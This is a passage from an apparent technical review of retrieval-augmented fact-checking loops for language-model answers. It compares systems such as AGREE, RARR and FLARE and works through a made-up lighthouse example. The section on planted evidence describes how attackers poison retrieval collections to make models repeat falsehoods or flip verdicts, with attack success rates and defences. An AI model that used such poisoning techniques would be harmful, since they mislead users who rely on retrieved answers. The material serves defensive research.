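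The score also has a flaw when used in a loop, because it counts only evidence that supports the claim as drafted. If the draft says automation happened in 1986, a page giving the year as 1994 would add nothing to the score, even though that page is the one needed to correct the draft. The comparison therefore can't show which kind of query is best at exposing a false claim.

Yan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for facts, based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

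> H(Q | X) ≥ log 2 + H(F | X)

X is the answer, F is the set of facts drawn from it, and Q is the set of questions written about it. The inequality means that, given the answer, the questions the model will write are more uncertain than the facts it will draw, and the paper links lower uncertainty to better retrieval. The log 2 term assumes that every fact needs at least two questions, one for each of the things it connects. That assumption often fails, because a single question such as "When did the Carrow Head light become automatic?" can be enough to cover a fact.

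### Searching for what is missing

A checker that has read the passages can state what evidence would settle a claim, as well as whether the claim failed. *VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to medical questions. Each search produces ten passages, and a verifier model with 8 billion parameters keeps those relevant to the question. If the passages kept so far are not enough to answer it, the verifier writes a "feedback query" that identifies the missing evidence. The relevant passages accumulate over up to three rounds, while each new set of results replaces the old candidates.

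In the lighthouse example, the verifier could flag that the newspaper describes the light as automatic without giving a date, and request the date. The resulting query specifies the subject and what information is missing, but leaves out the invented year.

However, VeReaFine writes its feedback query before drafting, as part of judging whether the passages can answer the question. After drafting, the verifier checks each claim, and if any fail, the generator revises the answer once using the passages it already has, without a new search. A verify-and-regenerate loop would have to write the feedback query after the claim check, which Phasook and colleagues did not test. They also did not compare their method with ordinary retrieval, because the shared task they entered allowed only three submissions.

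### AGREE's algorithm

AGREE, whose model lists its own unsupported sentences, searches after a claim fails. The procedure has two settings: k, the number of passages the model can read at once, which Ye and colleagues set to 5, and B, the maximum number of calls to the model, which they set to 4.

1. Search on the user's question and take the top k passages as the working set. Start two empty lists, one for cited passages and one for passages the model has seen.
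2. Have the model write an answer from the working set, cite passages for its sentences, and list the sentences that have no support.
3. Add the passages it cited to the cited list, without duplicates.
4. Add the whole working set to the seen list.
5. If there are unsupported sentences, search on them. If there are none, search on the user's question again.
6. Remove from the results every passage on the seen list.
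7. Put the cited passages first and the new ones after them, remove duplicates, and keep the first k as the next working set.
8. Go back to step 2 until the model has made B calls, then return the last answer and its citations.

Ye and colleagues found that writing a new answer each time gave more fluent text than editing the previous one.

Suppose the question about Carrow Head returns five passages, A to E. The draft cites A and B, and the model lists "The Carrow Head light became automatic in 1986" as unsupported. A search on that sentence returns six passages in the order F, B, G, H, D, I. B and D were among the first five passages, so step 6 removes them. Step 7 then lists A, B, F, G, H and I, and the limit of five cuts off I.

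| Passage | Content | Working set, call 1 | Working set, call 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heritage register | Yes, cited | Stays |
| B | Newspaper item | Yes, cited | Stays |
| C | Hotel page | Yes, not cited | Leaves |
| D | List of lighthouses | Yes, not cited | Leaves |
| E | Walking route | Yes, not cited | Leaves |
| F | Lighthouse-service history with the date 1994 | No | Enters |
| G | Page on a neighbouring light automated in 1986 | No | Enters |
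| H | General history of automation | No | Enters |
| I | Keeper's memoir | No | Cut at the limit |

In the second call, the model reads F, writes 1994 and cites F. The list of cited passages becomes A, B and F. If every claim is now supported, the next search uses the visitor's question and has to go past the first five results to find anything new. A later call can still include passage I because no earlier call has included it.

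Two examples from Ye and colleagues show both kinds of search. When asked where the largest recorded wave occurred, the model named Lituya Bay in Alaska but cited nothing for it. The system searched on that sentence and found a passage about the highest wave ever recorded, 524 metres, in the same bay. When asked who played the Weasley brothers in the Harry Potter films, the model named the actors who played the twins and supported its answer. Because there was no unsupported sentence to repair, the system searched on the question again and found the actor who played a third brother, Percy.

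Step 7 keeps the passages for supported claims at the front, which protects those claims but can also block new evidence. The cited list never shrinks, so once it holds five passages, a new search cannot change the passages the model receives, even if claims still fail. A loop that handles more than five claims needs a larger k or separate regeneration for each part of the answer.

Some doubtful claims also never trigger a search. When building their training data, Ye and colleagues added a citation only if a passage's entailment score for the sentence exceeded 0.7, but listed a sentence as unsupported only if no passage scored above 0.5. A sentence whose best score was 0.6 was therefore neither cited nor listed. A model trained on such examples may learn to treat similar sentences the same way.

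### Passages the system already held

*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gets more evidence without a new query. A large model answers the question from the top k passages and cites some of them. A smaller model then answers the same question from the cited passages alone. If the two answers share enough two-word sequences, the system accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise, it keeps the statements on which the two models agree, along with the passages cited for them. It fills the rest of the k places with the next passages from the original ranking and has the large model complete the answer.

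CaLM avoids query-writing errors, but all its evidence still comes from a search on the user's question. If the lighthouse-service history ranks fortieth for a question about age and visits, CaLM has to go through the passages above it first, while a search on the claim could find it immediately.

The system can also discard an answer that lacks only a citation, as CaLM's own illustration shows. The large model is asked for a film with Glenn Ford in the cast and gives two, but cites a passage for only one. The second passage in its working set identifies the other as Ford's first film. The system drops both that film and the passage, then moves on to the fourth and fifth passages.

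AGREE could fail in the same way. A search on an uncited claim would probably return the passage that supports it, and step 6 would remove that passage because the model had already seen it. Checking a flagged claim against every passage the system holds, not only those cited for it, before searching would guard against this.

Evidence from logic problems suggests that checking a failed claim against all the documents already retrieved could save many searches. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 230 claims that did not follow from the premises people had cited for them. Of these, 191 (83%) did follow from the problem's full set of premises. The share is likely to be lower for retrieved documents, because logic problems supply all their premises, but the check requires no search.

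### Searching only when the evidence leaves doubt

Searching for every sentence can make an answer worse as well as slower. FLARE searches only if its draft of the next sentence contains a word the model gave a probability below a set threshold. When Jiang and colleagues varied the threshold, accuracy on the two-article questions stopped improving once the system searched for more than about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, accuracy fell when the share passed 50%. They attribute the fall to noise from unnecessary passages.

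FLARE relies on the confidence of the model that writes the answer. A loop can instead use the checker's score. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) describes a system that does this for scientific claims that each come with one document. The system splits a claim into short facts, finds the part of the document closest to each fact, and uses MiniCheck to estimate the probability that the text supports it. A fact scoring 0.80 or more counts as supported and one scoring 0.25 or less as refuted, and the system searches the web only for facts that score in between.

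The system searches the web with a query that restates the fact and includes the local text as context. The search covers a fixed list of sources, including PubMed, the World Health Organization and Wikipedia. The system summarizes the results, adds the summary to the local text, and scores the fact again. If the web results conflict with the document, it gives no verdict. Most facts did not need the web search, but removing it lowered the F1 score on 300 biomedical claims from 66.7% to 62.0%.

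Searching local documents first and the web second makes sense for a private collection too, but the lower threshold would make a loop skip some searches it needs. MiniCheck estimates only support, so a low score can mean either that the document contradicts the claim or that it doesn't mention it. The 1986 claim scored 0.10 in the earlier made-up example, so Vinod's rule would call it refuted and skip the search. This problem could not appear in the test because the document either supported or contradicted each of the 300 claims. A loop would have to search on low scores as well, or use a checker that distinguishes claims the document contradicts from claims it doesn't mention.

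Searching the web can also disclose confidential text. Including the local text in the query is harmless if it comes from a published abstract, but if it comes from a private report, the query sends part of that report to the search provider. A query that contains only the claim discloses less, and a neutral question discloses even less.

### When the query repeats the error

A query built from a false claim contains the false detail. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. A search on that sentence favors pages that mention Biden and Pennsylvania together, and some may seem to confirm the claim. Passage G in the lighthouse example is similarly misleading because it has the right subject matter and year but is about the wrong lighthouse.

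The queries described so far differ in whether they carry the doubtful detail.

| Type of query | Example for the flagged claim | Contains 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The Carrow Head light became automatic in 1986 | Yes |
| The claim with the doubtful word removed | The Carrow Head light became automatic in | No |
| Yes-or-no question | Did the Carrow Head light become automatic in 1986? | Yes |
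| Open question | When did the Carrow Head light become automatic? | No |
| Missing evidence | Date of automation, Carrow Head light | No |

Jiang and colleagues tested removing doubtful words from the search query on the two-article questions. Searching with the complete sentence gave 48.8% correct answers. Removing every word with a probability below 0.4 raised this to 51.0%, and a higher cut-off of 0.6 gave 50.6%. The test used at most 500 questions, so the best gain was at most 11 more correct answers. On two other tasks, searching with open questions about the doubtful words did about as well as removing them. The questions scored 46.2% and removal 45.7% on one task, and both scored 53.4% on the other.

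A question made from a claim can still assume that the claim is true. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) pairs "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" with "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" The second question assumes that eating the seeds is harmful. Similarly, asking which Chinese province fortune cookies came from assumes that they came from China. A question generator working from a false claim can easily produce this kind of question.

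A presupposition in the question affects the answer even when the evidence is good. In tests on health questions, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that answers were correct most often when the question presupposed the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it presupposed something false. This order held across all the models and datasets, and a false presupposition often outweighed helpful documents. The loop writes its query before the truth is known, so a neutral question is the safest choice. For the same reason, the repair step should not receive the false claim as an established fact.

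*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of how slanted wording changes a search. It used a fact-checking system that has Llama 3.1 write imaginary articles about a claim and then searches for real text that resembles them. For each of 500 claims, the model wrote articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view. Of all the documents found using the supporting or refuting articles, 42% were found using both. For the refuting and balanced articles, the figure was 56%. If the two sets in each comparison were the same size, about 41% of the documents in one set were missing from the other in the first comparison, and about 28% in the second.

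The verdicts changed much less. Searching with supporting articles shifted verdicts from "refuted" to "supported" by four percentage points, and the other two versions changed the verdicts by less than one point. These are net changes, so verdicts that switched in opposite directions would cancel out. The benchmark's overall score fell from 0.518 to 0.48 with supporting articles. The slant was also weaker than intended, because the model refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims.

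*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports much larger effects when search agents were given a wrong hypothesis before they started looking. Accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 points, though the loss varied widely between agents. The test collections held equal amounts of evidence for the wrong and the right answer, but each side had its own vocabulary. An agent that repeated the hypothesis's words would therefore find mainly evidence for the wrong answer, so the researchers could not tell whether agents favored that answer or just reused its vocabulary. Real documents seldom divide so neatly, which may be why Bakke and Heggelund saw so little change.

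The agents also failed at different points. Searches by GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol tended to miss the opposing evidence, a problem that a better query might fix. Qwen3-Next found the evidence but tended not to open it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened the evidence and still gave the wrong answer.

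## Missing, mistaken and planted evidence

In the lighthouse example, the second search found a page with the right date. A search can also return nothing about the claim, conflicting passages, or a page with wrong information. Someone may have written that page to mislead the system.

### When the collection lacks the fact

A retriever returns its closest matches even when none of them answers the query. Suppose the model had given the correct year, 1994, from its training, but no document about Carrow Head gave a date. The checker would flag the claim, and the new search might return the page about a neighbouring light automated in 1986. An editor that treated this page as a correction would replace 1994 with 1986.

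The RARR system of Gao and colleagues made this kind of mistake. A draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* ran on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search found a page advertising the series on MeTV, which showed reruns much later. RARR changed NBC to MeTV and kept the dates.

As a safeguard, RARR has a model work out how the draft and the passage would each answer the search question, and the editor changes the draft only if the answers differ. The MeTV page got past this test because it does name a channel. In one example without the safeguard, the draft said ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. A retrieved passage described ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general, and the editor replaced the currents with ballast water. On Natural Questions, removing the safeguard cut the share of text preserved from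 89.6% to 82.6% and the attribution score after editing from 54.9 to 50.6, so the extra edits left the answers less well supported. On StrategyQA, the attribution score rose by 1.8 points.

Bronder's experiment showed that deleting unsupported claims also removes some true ones. Gao and colleagues found that searches did poorly on claims such as "Video games require electricity". Because this is obvious to most people, the results tended to cover related topics instead. RARR usually keeps claims it cannot support, so it preserves true statements like this one but also invented ones.

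A system can also keep a true claim but cite a passage that doesn't support it, in which case the loop should replace the citation and leave the claim alone. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare the facts in answers about videos with the clips cited for them. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86.0% of questions correctly but scored 24.8 out of 100 for attribution, which measures whether the cited clips are relevant and sufficient. The attribution score is rough because it covers only ten questions.

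### Separating "not mentioned" from "contradicted"

Many of these bad edits come from treating evidence that doesn't address a claim as evidence against it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, allows the judge to label a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the label must be "insufficient". According to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses the two and inflates the rate of false claims. The instructions in *ElementCheck* (2026) add that evidence is insufficient if it mentions the right things but doesn't confirm the relationship between them, which is the problem with the ballast-water passage.

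If the retrieved passages don't address a claim, as in the lighthouse example, the system should search again or delete the claim. It should substitute a new value only when a passage about the same subject contradicts the original and provides the replacement.

Checkers can also overlook evidence they already have. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) identified 33 cases in which the system had all the reference evidence but still returned "not enough information". Some came from the judge, which treated the phrase "started living" as too ambiguous to match with a birth. Others came from the program that validated the judge's replies. In five cases, the judge reasoned that a claim was false but entered "supported" in the verdict field, and the program converted the mismatch to "not enough information". In two more, two passages together supported the claim, but the program required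 a single passage to support it. In all these cases, a loop would search for evidence it already had.

### Sources that disagree

Suppose the lighthouse-service history gives 1994 and a tourist website gives 1993. The attribution score described earlier takes the highest entailment score from any passage, so either year would pass and the reader would not learn that the sources disagree. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) makes the general point that scoring passages one at a time misses unresolved conflicts between them. A loop can catch these conflicts if it also records which passages contradict a claim that another passage supports. *ElementCheck* has a separate verdict for such cases, "Conflicting Evidence".

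The system then has to decide which source to prefer, and there is little data for testing that decision. *CoVer* (2026) compares its own datasets with five earlier ones, including AVeriTeC and WikiContradict, and none of the five has labels for which piece of evidence should take priority. One of the new datasets adds such labels to conflicting Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X.

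Preferring the newer source can introduce errors. Gao and colleagues describe a draft which claimed that California produces the most peaches of any US state. A search using the sentence itself found an article that supported the claim, while a search using a neutral question found a newer article in which South Carolina had overtaken California. But US agricultural statistics have long put California far ahead, so revising the draft to match the newer article would have replaced a true claim with a false one.

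### When the reference uses another convention

Two sources can also give different numbers and both be right. The Carrow Head tower is 31 metres tall, but an official list of lights might give 52 metres, the height of the lamp above sea level. A checker that compared only the numbers would report a contradiction, and the repair would replace a correct height.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, found this problem on a large scale. They checked language models' answers against scientific databases, including answers about a material's band gap, the energy an electron needs to move freely and carry current. The reference values came from a standard method of calculation that underestimates measured gaps by 1 to 2 electronvolts, while the models usually gave measured values. Of the 116 answers flagged as errors, 107 (92%) were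 correct experimental values. When the researchers accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to 0%. The 0% is not quite consistent with the nine remaining flags, but nearly all the apparent errors came from the choice of reference.

The same change only slightly lowered the error rate for formation energy (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements), from 33.7% to 31.3%. Calculated and measured formation energies differ by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average, and most of the errors were real.

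Mismatched conventions also caused harmful repairs in a test on physical constants. The Sackur–Tetrode constant, used to calculate the entropy of a gas, has two accepted values because reference tables use two standard pressures. The checker's reference followed the older convention, so the checker flagged correct modern values, and some rewrites made them wrong. In the two strongest models, the loop spoiled five correct answers about constants, but none after Polat and colleagues corrected the reference. They recommend settling the convention before checking, accepting any documented one, and never "correcting" a measured value to a calculated one.

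### How planted text passes the check

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker adds text to the collection so that the retriever will find it and the model will repeat a false statement. The attacker needs no access to the model, only to a source the system reads, such as a wiki or a public website. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could place malicious content in widely used datasets, including copies of Wikipedia, for less than $60.

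An entailment check gives no protection against planted evidence because, as with the misprinted tower height, it compares the claim only with the documents. It can even lead the editor to add the attacker's error to a correct draft. Suppose the draft correctly states that the Carrow Head light became automatic in 1994, but a planted page gives the year as 1979. The checker flags 1994, the editor changes it to 1979, and the false date passes the next check.

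Mishra and colleagues point out that each retrieval is another chance to bring in planted text. If every search had an independent 1% chance of returning a planted passage, ten searches would have a 9.6% chance of returning at least one. The searches in a loop may be riskier than average because they look for facts that the first set of passages did not support. The collection may hold few genuine passages about those facts, so a planted passage would have few others to outrank.

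In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that one attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3% as they added documents containing the correct answers.

Variation in the wording of claim-specific queries may not make them hard to target with planted documents. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that, on 162 long scientific queries, planted documents that matched only about a fifth of the query's terms still reached the results 39.5% of the time with one type of retriever.

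### Poisoning tests on loops and checkers

Zhang and colleagues' poisoning benchmark includes three systems that can search more than once. IRCoT alternates reasoning and searching, RQ-RAG rewrites its queries, and FLARE searches only when the model is unsure of its next sentence. None of them checks finished claims against evidence. The table shows the range of results across seven attacks, each aimed at a specific false answer, first on Natural Questions and then on a version of it with many more correct documents.

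| System | Attack success, original | Accuracy, original | Attack success, enlarged | Accuracy, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 51–97% | 1–33% | 0–20% | 74–97% |
| IRCoT | 51–97% | 0–34% | 0–18% | 74–95% |
| RQ-RAG | 57–73% | 14–28% | 1–10% | 89–96% |
| FLARE | 4–12% | 64–68% | 0–2% | 75–78% |

Searching repeatedly gave IRCoT almost no protection. FLARE did much better because it often skipped the search and so did not retrieve the planted text, but it also missed good evidence. On the enlarged collection, FLARE's accuracy stayed below 80%, while RQ-RAG's was about 90% or higher.

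Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) find in *KidnapRAG* that systems that plan their own searches can ignore a weakly relevant planted passage and continue with the user's question. However, the attack they designed for these systems gradually diverts the searches and is more effective than earlier attacks.

The closest test of a checking step is *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which attacked fact-checking systems that retrieve passages and label a claim supported or refuted. An attack counted as a success only if it switched the verdict from one to the other. Fewer than one in a million passages were planted, and genuine evidence remained available. Even with strong counter-evidence present, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against open models, 67% against reasoning models and 65% against commercial ones. With Llama 3.3 70B reading ten passages, one planted passage flipped between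 43% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the subject, and five flipped between 73% and 85%.

A loop relies on the same kind of verdict, so these results are a serious warning. But no published test appears to cover the full sequence, in which a claim fails its check, a search on that claim returns planted text, and the system rewrites the answer using that text. So it is unclear how often a second check or a later round would correct the resulting error.

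Laboratory results may also overstate the danger to some deployed systems. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) notes that commercial systems usually cut documents into chunks and rank the results a second time, and that planted text that succeeds in simpler tests may not survive both steps. It then presents an attack adapted to these steps.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to tell the model to scrutinize retrieved text. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that earlier attacks' average success rate fell from 82.3% to 22.3% with this instruction. The paper attributes the drop partly to the model comparing passages with what it already knows. This comparison should help least with facts the model does not know, which are the ones it most needs to search for.

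An allow-list restricts searches to approved sources. This keeps out unknown websites but not bad edits to an approved wiki, and how much information it misses depends on the subject. When Polat and colleagues looked up names in trusted databases, they found all 141 molecules but only 27 of 127 crystal structures (21%) and 23 of 101 formation energies (23%). With so many values missing, the models stated no readable formation energy in 56% of cases, compared with 8% when they answered without retrieval. A trusted source can also return a correct fact about the wrong thing, as when a lookup for the mineral rutile returned the structure of a different crystal form of the same compound.

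Requiring sources to agree makes a single planted page less effective, but it also rules out true claims that have only one source, like the 1994 date. Zhang and colleagues' poisoning tests include several related defences. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents lead to its answer. RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and combines the results. TrustRAG removes suspicious groups of passages and also draws on the model's own knowledge. The last column shows accuracy against an attack whose planted text was never retrieved, which gives a rough idea of how much each defence lowers accuracy in normal use.

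| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy when no planted text arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51–97% | 1–33% | 99% |
| InstructRAG | 36–62% | 37–57% | 98% |
| RobustRAG | 23–31% | 39–46% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 3–6% | 68–72% | 82% |

TrustRAG appears to perform best under attack, but on the enlarged collection it wrongly discarded 91–100% of the clean passages. A loop that did this would discard most of the sound evidence it had just retrieved.

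Agreement also means little if the sources are not independent, because an attacker can plant several pages that repeat the same falsehood. *RAGuard* (2026) looks for suspicious passages by removing them one at a time and measuring how much the answer changes. If several planted passages agree, removing one changes little. Repeating the test after each removal might expose the rest, but removing two passages out of five could take ten calls to the model, and the paper leaves measuring this to later work. In a loop, the one genuine passage with the missing date would also look suspicious, because removing it would change the answer.

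Provenance records can help establish whether sources are independent. They show where a passage came from, when it appeared and who could edit it, so the system can count three copies of one press release as a single source. The studies above do not measure how many true claims a loop would discard if it required such records.

Other filters look for passages that differ from the rest. One had a reported detection rate of 94% against earlier attacks, but Qazi and colleagues found that it caught only 27–38% of fluent false passages written by a language model. Their own filter, which compares the meaning and vocabulary of 20 retrieved passages and keeps the ten least suspicious, caught 70–86%. On clean collections, it changed the fact-checker's F1 score by at most 0.012.

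Filtering may do more harm in a loop than it did in this test. Qazi and colleagues planted text only in the evidence used to train the fact-checker, and the evidence it read during the test was clean. A loop also often needs one unusual passage. If 19 pages about Carrow Head discuss walks and opening hours and one gives the date of automation, a filter that removes pages unlike the rest may remove the one the loop needs. Sung and colleagues report a similar problem with a filter based on word overlap, which removed planted documents but could sharply reduce the quality of ordinary search results.

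## Repairing the answer

Once the loop has new evidence, it has to change the answer. The table shows five ways to repair the lighthouse answer after the second search finds the page that gives 1994.

| Action | Result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | The sentence about automation disappears | The reader loses the information, including any part that had support |
| Substitute source text | "The last keepers left Carrow Head in 1994, when the light became automatic." | The source sentence may not fit the text or may miss the point |
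| Rewrite the claim | "The light became automatic in 1994." | The new sentence may contain a new error |
| Edit the passage | The original answer, with 1994 in place of 1986 | The model may also change supported sentences |
| Regenerate the answer | A new answer written from all three passages | Any claim may change, appear or vanish |

### Deleting claims

Deletion can damage the remaining text, even though it looks like the safest choice because it adds nothing. Without the first sentence of the lighthouse answer, readers can't tell what "It" refers to in "It stands 31 metres tall." Deletion also distorts the score, because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims.

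*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much a strict filter can remove. The system scores each claim by how closely it resembles the retrieved passages and deletes claims that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold using 30 questions with labeled claims, so that a target share of answers should contain only supported claims. With 30 questions and a target of 95%, the threshold equals the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set, so a single high-scoring error determines how much the system deletes from every other answer.

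Before filtering, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions were fully supported. After filtering at the 95% target, only 17% of answers still contained a claim, and 89% of those were fully supported. The usual measure also counts empty answers as fully supported, which raises the figure to about 98%. Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA had the best result, with 60% of answers keeping at least one claim. Each test used only 30 questions at a time, so 17% is about five answers.

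*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA. 97% of answers counted as fully supported, but only 11% kept any claims, and 78% of those were fully supported. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) adds that a filter can score well by leaving only vague statements. The paper proposes measuring how many answers are non-empty and whether they still contain enough to answer the question. A loop with a good entailment checker should delete fewer supported claims than Rehman and Yeh's filter, which scores resemblance. But reporting only the loop's share of unsupported claims could hide the same kind of loss.

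### Deletion, source text and rewriting compared

The Leiden study, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compares three repair methods on the 916 flagged RAGTruth answers used to test its checker. The checker gave 3,014 (38%) of the 7,926 claims in those answers a support score below 0.50, the threshold for repair.

One version of the system deletes all 3,014 claims. Another replaces each claim with the source fragment that overlaps it most, or deletes the claim if the fragment fails a final test. The last version has a small language model rewrite each claim. If the rewrite fails the test, the system tries the source fragment, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim. The test rejects any replacement containing numbers, dates or names that do not appear in the source, then runs the checker again on the edited text.

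The three methods gave different results for the earlier example, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." Deletion removed the supported prison term along with the unsupported date. Substitution gave "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and the model's rewrite was "She could face 15 years in prison." All three methods use the same evidence as the original answer, so none could supply the date of the arrest.

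Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained any unsupported text. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published differences.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Answers judged faulty by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
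| Answers judged faulty by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Answers judged faulty by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Every judge found the fewest faulty answers after deletion and the most after rewriting, but the size of the improvement depended on the judge. The share of faulty answers fell by 39.2 points with deletion and 28.4 with rewriting under Qwen, but by only 4.3 and 1.5 points under Gemma. Gemma rated almost every answer faulty, accepting only 2.3% of the answers in which people had marked no errors, while Qwen accepted 25.6%. Qwen's figures may overstate the benefit of the repairs, because the same model was also the checker that chose which claims to remove. But the judges gave one verdict per answer, so an answer with four errors still counted as faulty after a repair removed three of them.

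The label "rewriting" is also misleading, because the system deleted more than half of the flagged claims. The model proposed 1,686 rewrites, of which 913 passed the final test. The system replaced another 459 claims with source text and deleted the remaining 1,642. The experiment therefore compares deleting every flagged claim with a mixture of rewriting, replacement and deletion. The mixture also leaves more text in which a judge can find fault.

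The system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited. Across all the clean answers, deletion kept 74.6% of the text and rewriting kept 90.0%. False alarms are the likely cause of these edits, since they made up about 60% of the checker's flags in validation. The researchers could not tell how many edits damaged sound answers and how many removed errors that the annotators had missed.

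Keeping more text does not necessarily make an answer more useful. One flagged claim described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual. The substitution version replaced it with a source sentence that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The replacement passed the test because it came from the source, and it counted as retained text, but it did not describe the ambiance. Rewriting did better with a set of computer instructions, correcting "Default browser section" to "Web browser section" and leaving the step readable. The Leiden researchers did not measure completeness, fluency or helpfulness, so their results can't show which repair is best for readers.

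### Editing a passage

RARR, the system by Gao and colleagues, edits the answer in place, using one piece of evidence at a time. If the agreement step described earlier finds a conflict between the answer and the evidence, an editing model identifies the words that need to change, then rewrites the answer. In the nostril example, it picks out the 45-minute interval and changes it to two hours. RARR then compares the next piece of evidence with the edited answer, so an early mistake can affect later edits.

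The editor sometimes makes the passage closely resemble the evidence and loses most of the original. RARR therefore rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text. In the lighthouse answer, this rule would allow changing the year or deleting the sentence but reject a complete rewrite.

The earlier measure of text preserved also counts characters, so it can miss a small change that reverses the meaning, such as inserting "not" before "climb". Gao and colleagues therefore also have people judge whether a revision keeps the original intent:

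> Combined preservation = intent preserved (1 or 0) × max(0, 1 − character edits / original length)

A revision that changes the draft's intent gets a preservation score (P) of zero, however small the edit. Attribution (A) is the share of sentences that people judge the evidence to support. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2AP / (A + P), which is low if either is low, so a system can't score well by copying a source or leaving the draft alone. The table compares RARR with two earlier systems on Natural Questions. EFEC is a correction model trained on single sentences, and LaMDA is a dialogue model that searches and revises its own replies.

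| System | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent preserved | Combined preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26.0% | 21.1% | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% | 83.1% | 57.0 |

EFEC increased support for the answers more than RARR did, but often by discarding most of the text. One draft named the head of an Indian pay commission and said the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. RARR corrected 2016 to 2015. EFEC reduced the passage to a single, fully supported sentence about the commission's creation. A good repair can still change some of the text. When the researchers edited 30 answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, they preserved 88% of the text.

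Small edits can also make an answer inconsistent. In one draft, Homer Simpson had five fingers on each hand and so needed only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but kept the conclusion. On StrategyQA, where answers are chains of reasoning like this one, revisions by all three systems lowered the accuracy of the final yes-or-no answer by up to 2.6%. On Natural Questions, where the answers are mostly separate facts, RARR's revisions raised accuracy by about 5%.

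### Regenerating the whole answer

AGREE, the system by Ye and colleagues, regenerates the answer each time to keep it fluent. Regenerating also lets the model adjust a conclusion when a fact behind it changes.

*Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) describes LLM-Augmenter, an early system of this kind. It retrieves evidence, has ChatGPT draft an answer and scores the draft. If the score is too low, the system adds feedback to the prompt and has ChatGPT try again, until a draft passes. In one example, a user asks which 2013 Los Angeles Galaxy player came from a team with 12 international titles. ChatGPT names Jaime Penedo in its draft and credits his former club, C.S.D. Municipal, with 12 titles. The feedback is that the evidence confirms the transfer but does not give the number of titles.

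In the main experiments, the feedback was usually much simpler: "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again." On customer-service questions, this raised the score from 34.1 to 37.4. When ChatGPT criticized its own draft in more detail, the score was 37.1, so the extra detail brought no measurable gain. Drafting two answers and keeping the better one helped much less than feedback.

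The score measures how many words the answer and the evidence share, which is a poor test of whether the evidence supports the answer. "The light became automatic in 1986" shares most of its words with a page that gives the year as 1994. The system also uses a similar score to decide when to try again, so it is partly graded on the measure it tries to raise. Human raters preferred the full system to ChatGPT alone, but that comparison includes the benefit of retrieval, and the raters seldom agreed with one another.

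A generic request to try again can help if the model already has the evidence in its context, as it did here. In Bronder's experiment it did not have the evidence, and an extra turn without new information repaired nothing. In the repairs that did succeed there, the model only withdrew the claim, and the test did not ask it to write a correct replacement.

The main danger of regeneration is that it reopens claims that had already passed. Suppose the model receives all three passages and writes a new lighthouse answer:

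> The 31-metre Carrow Head lighthouse was built in 1871 and was the last on its coast to lose its keepers, in 1994. Visitors can climb it in summer.

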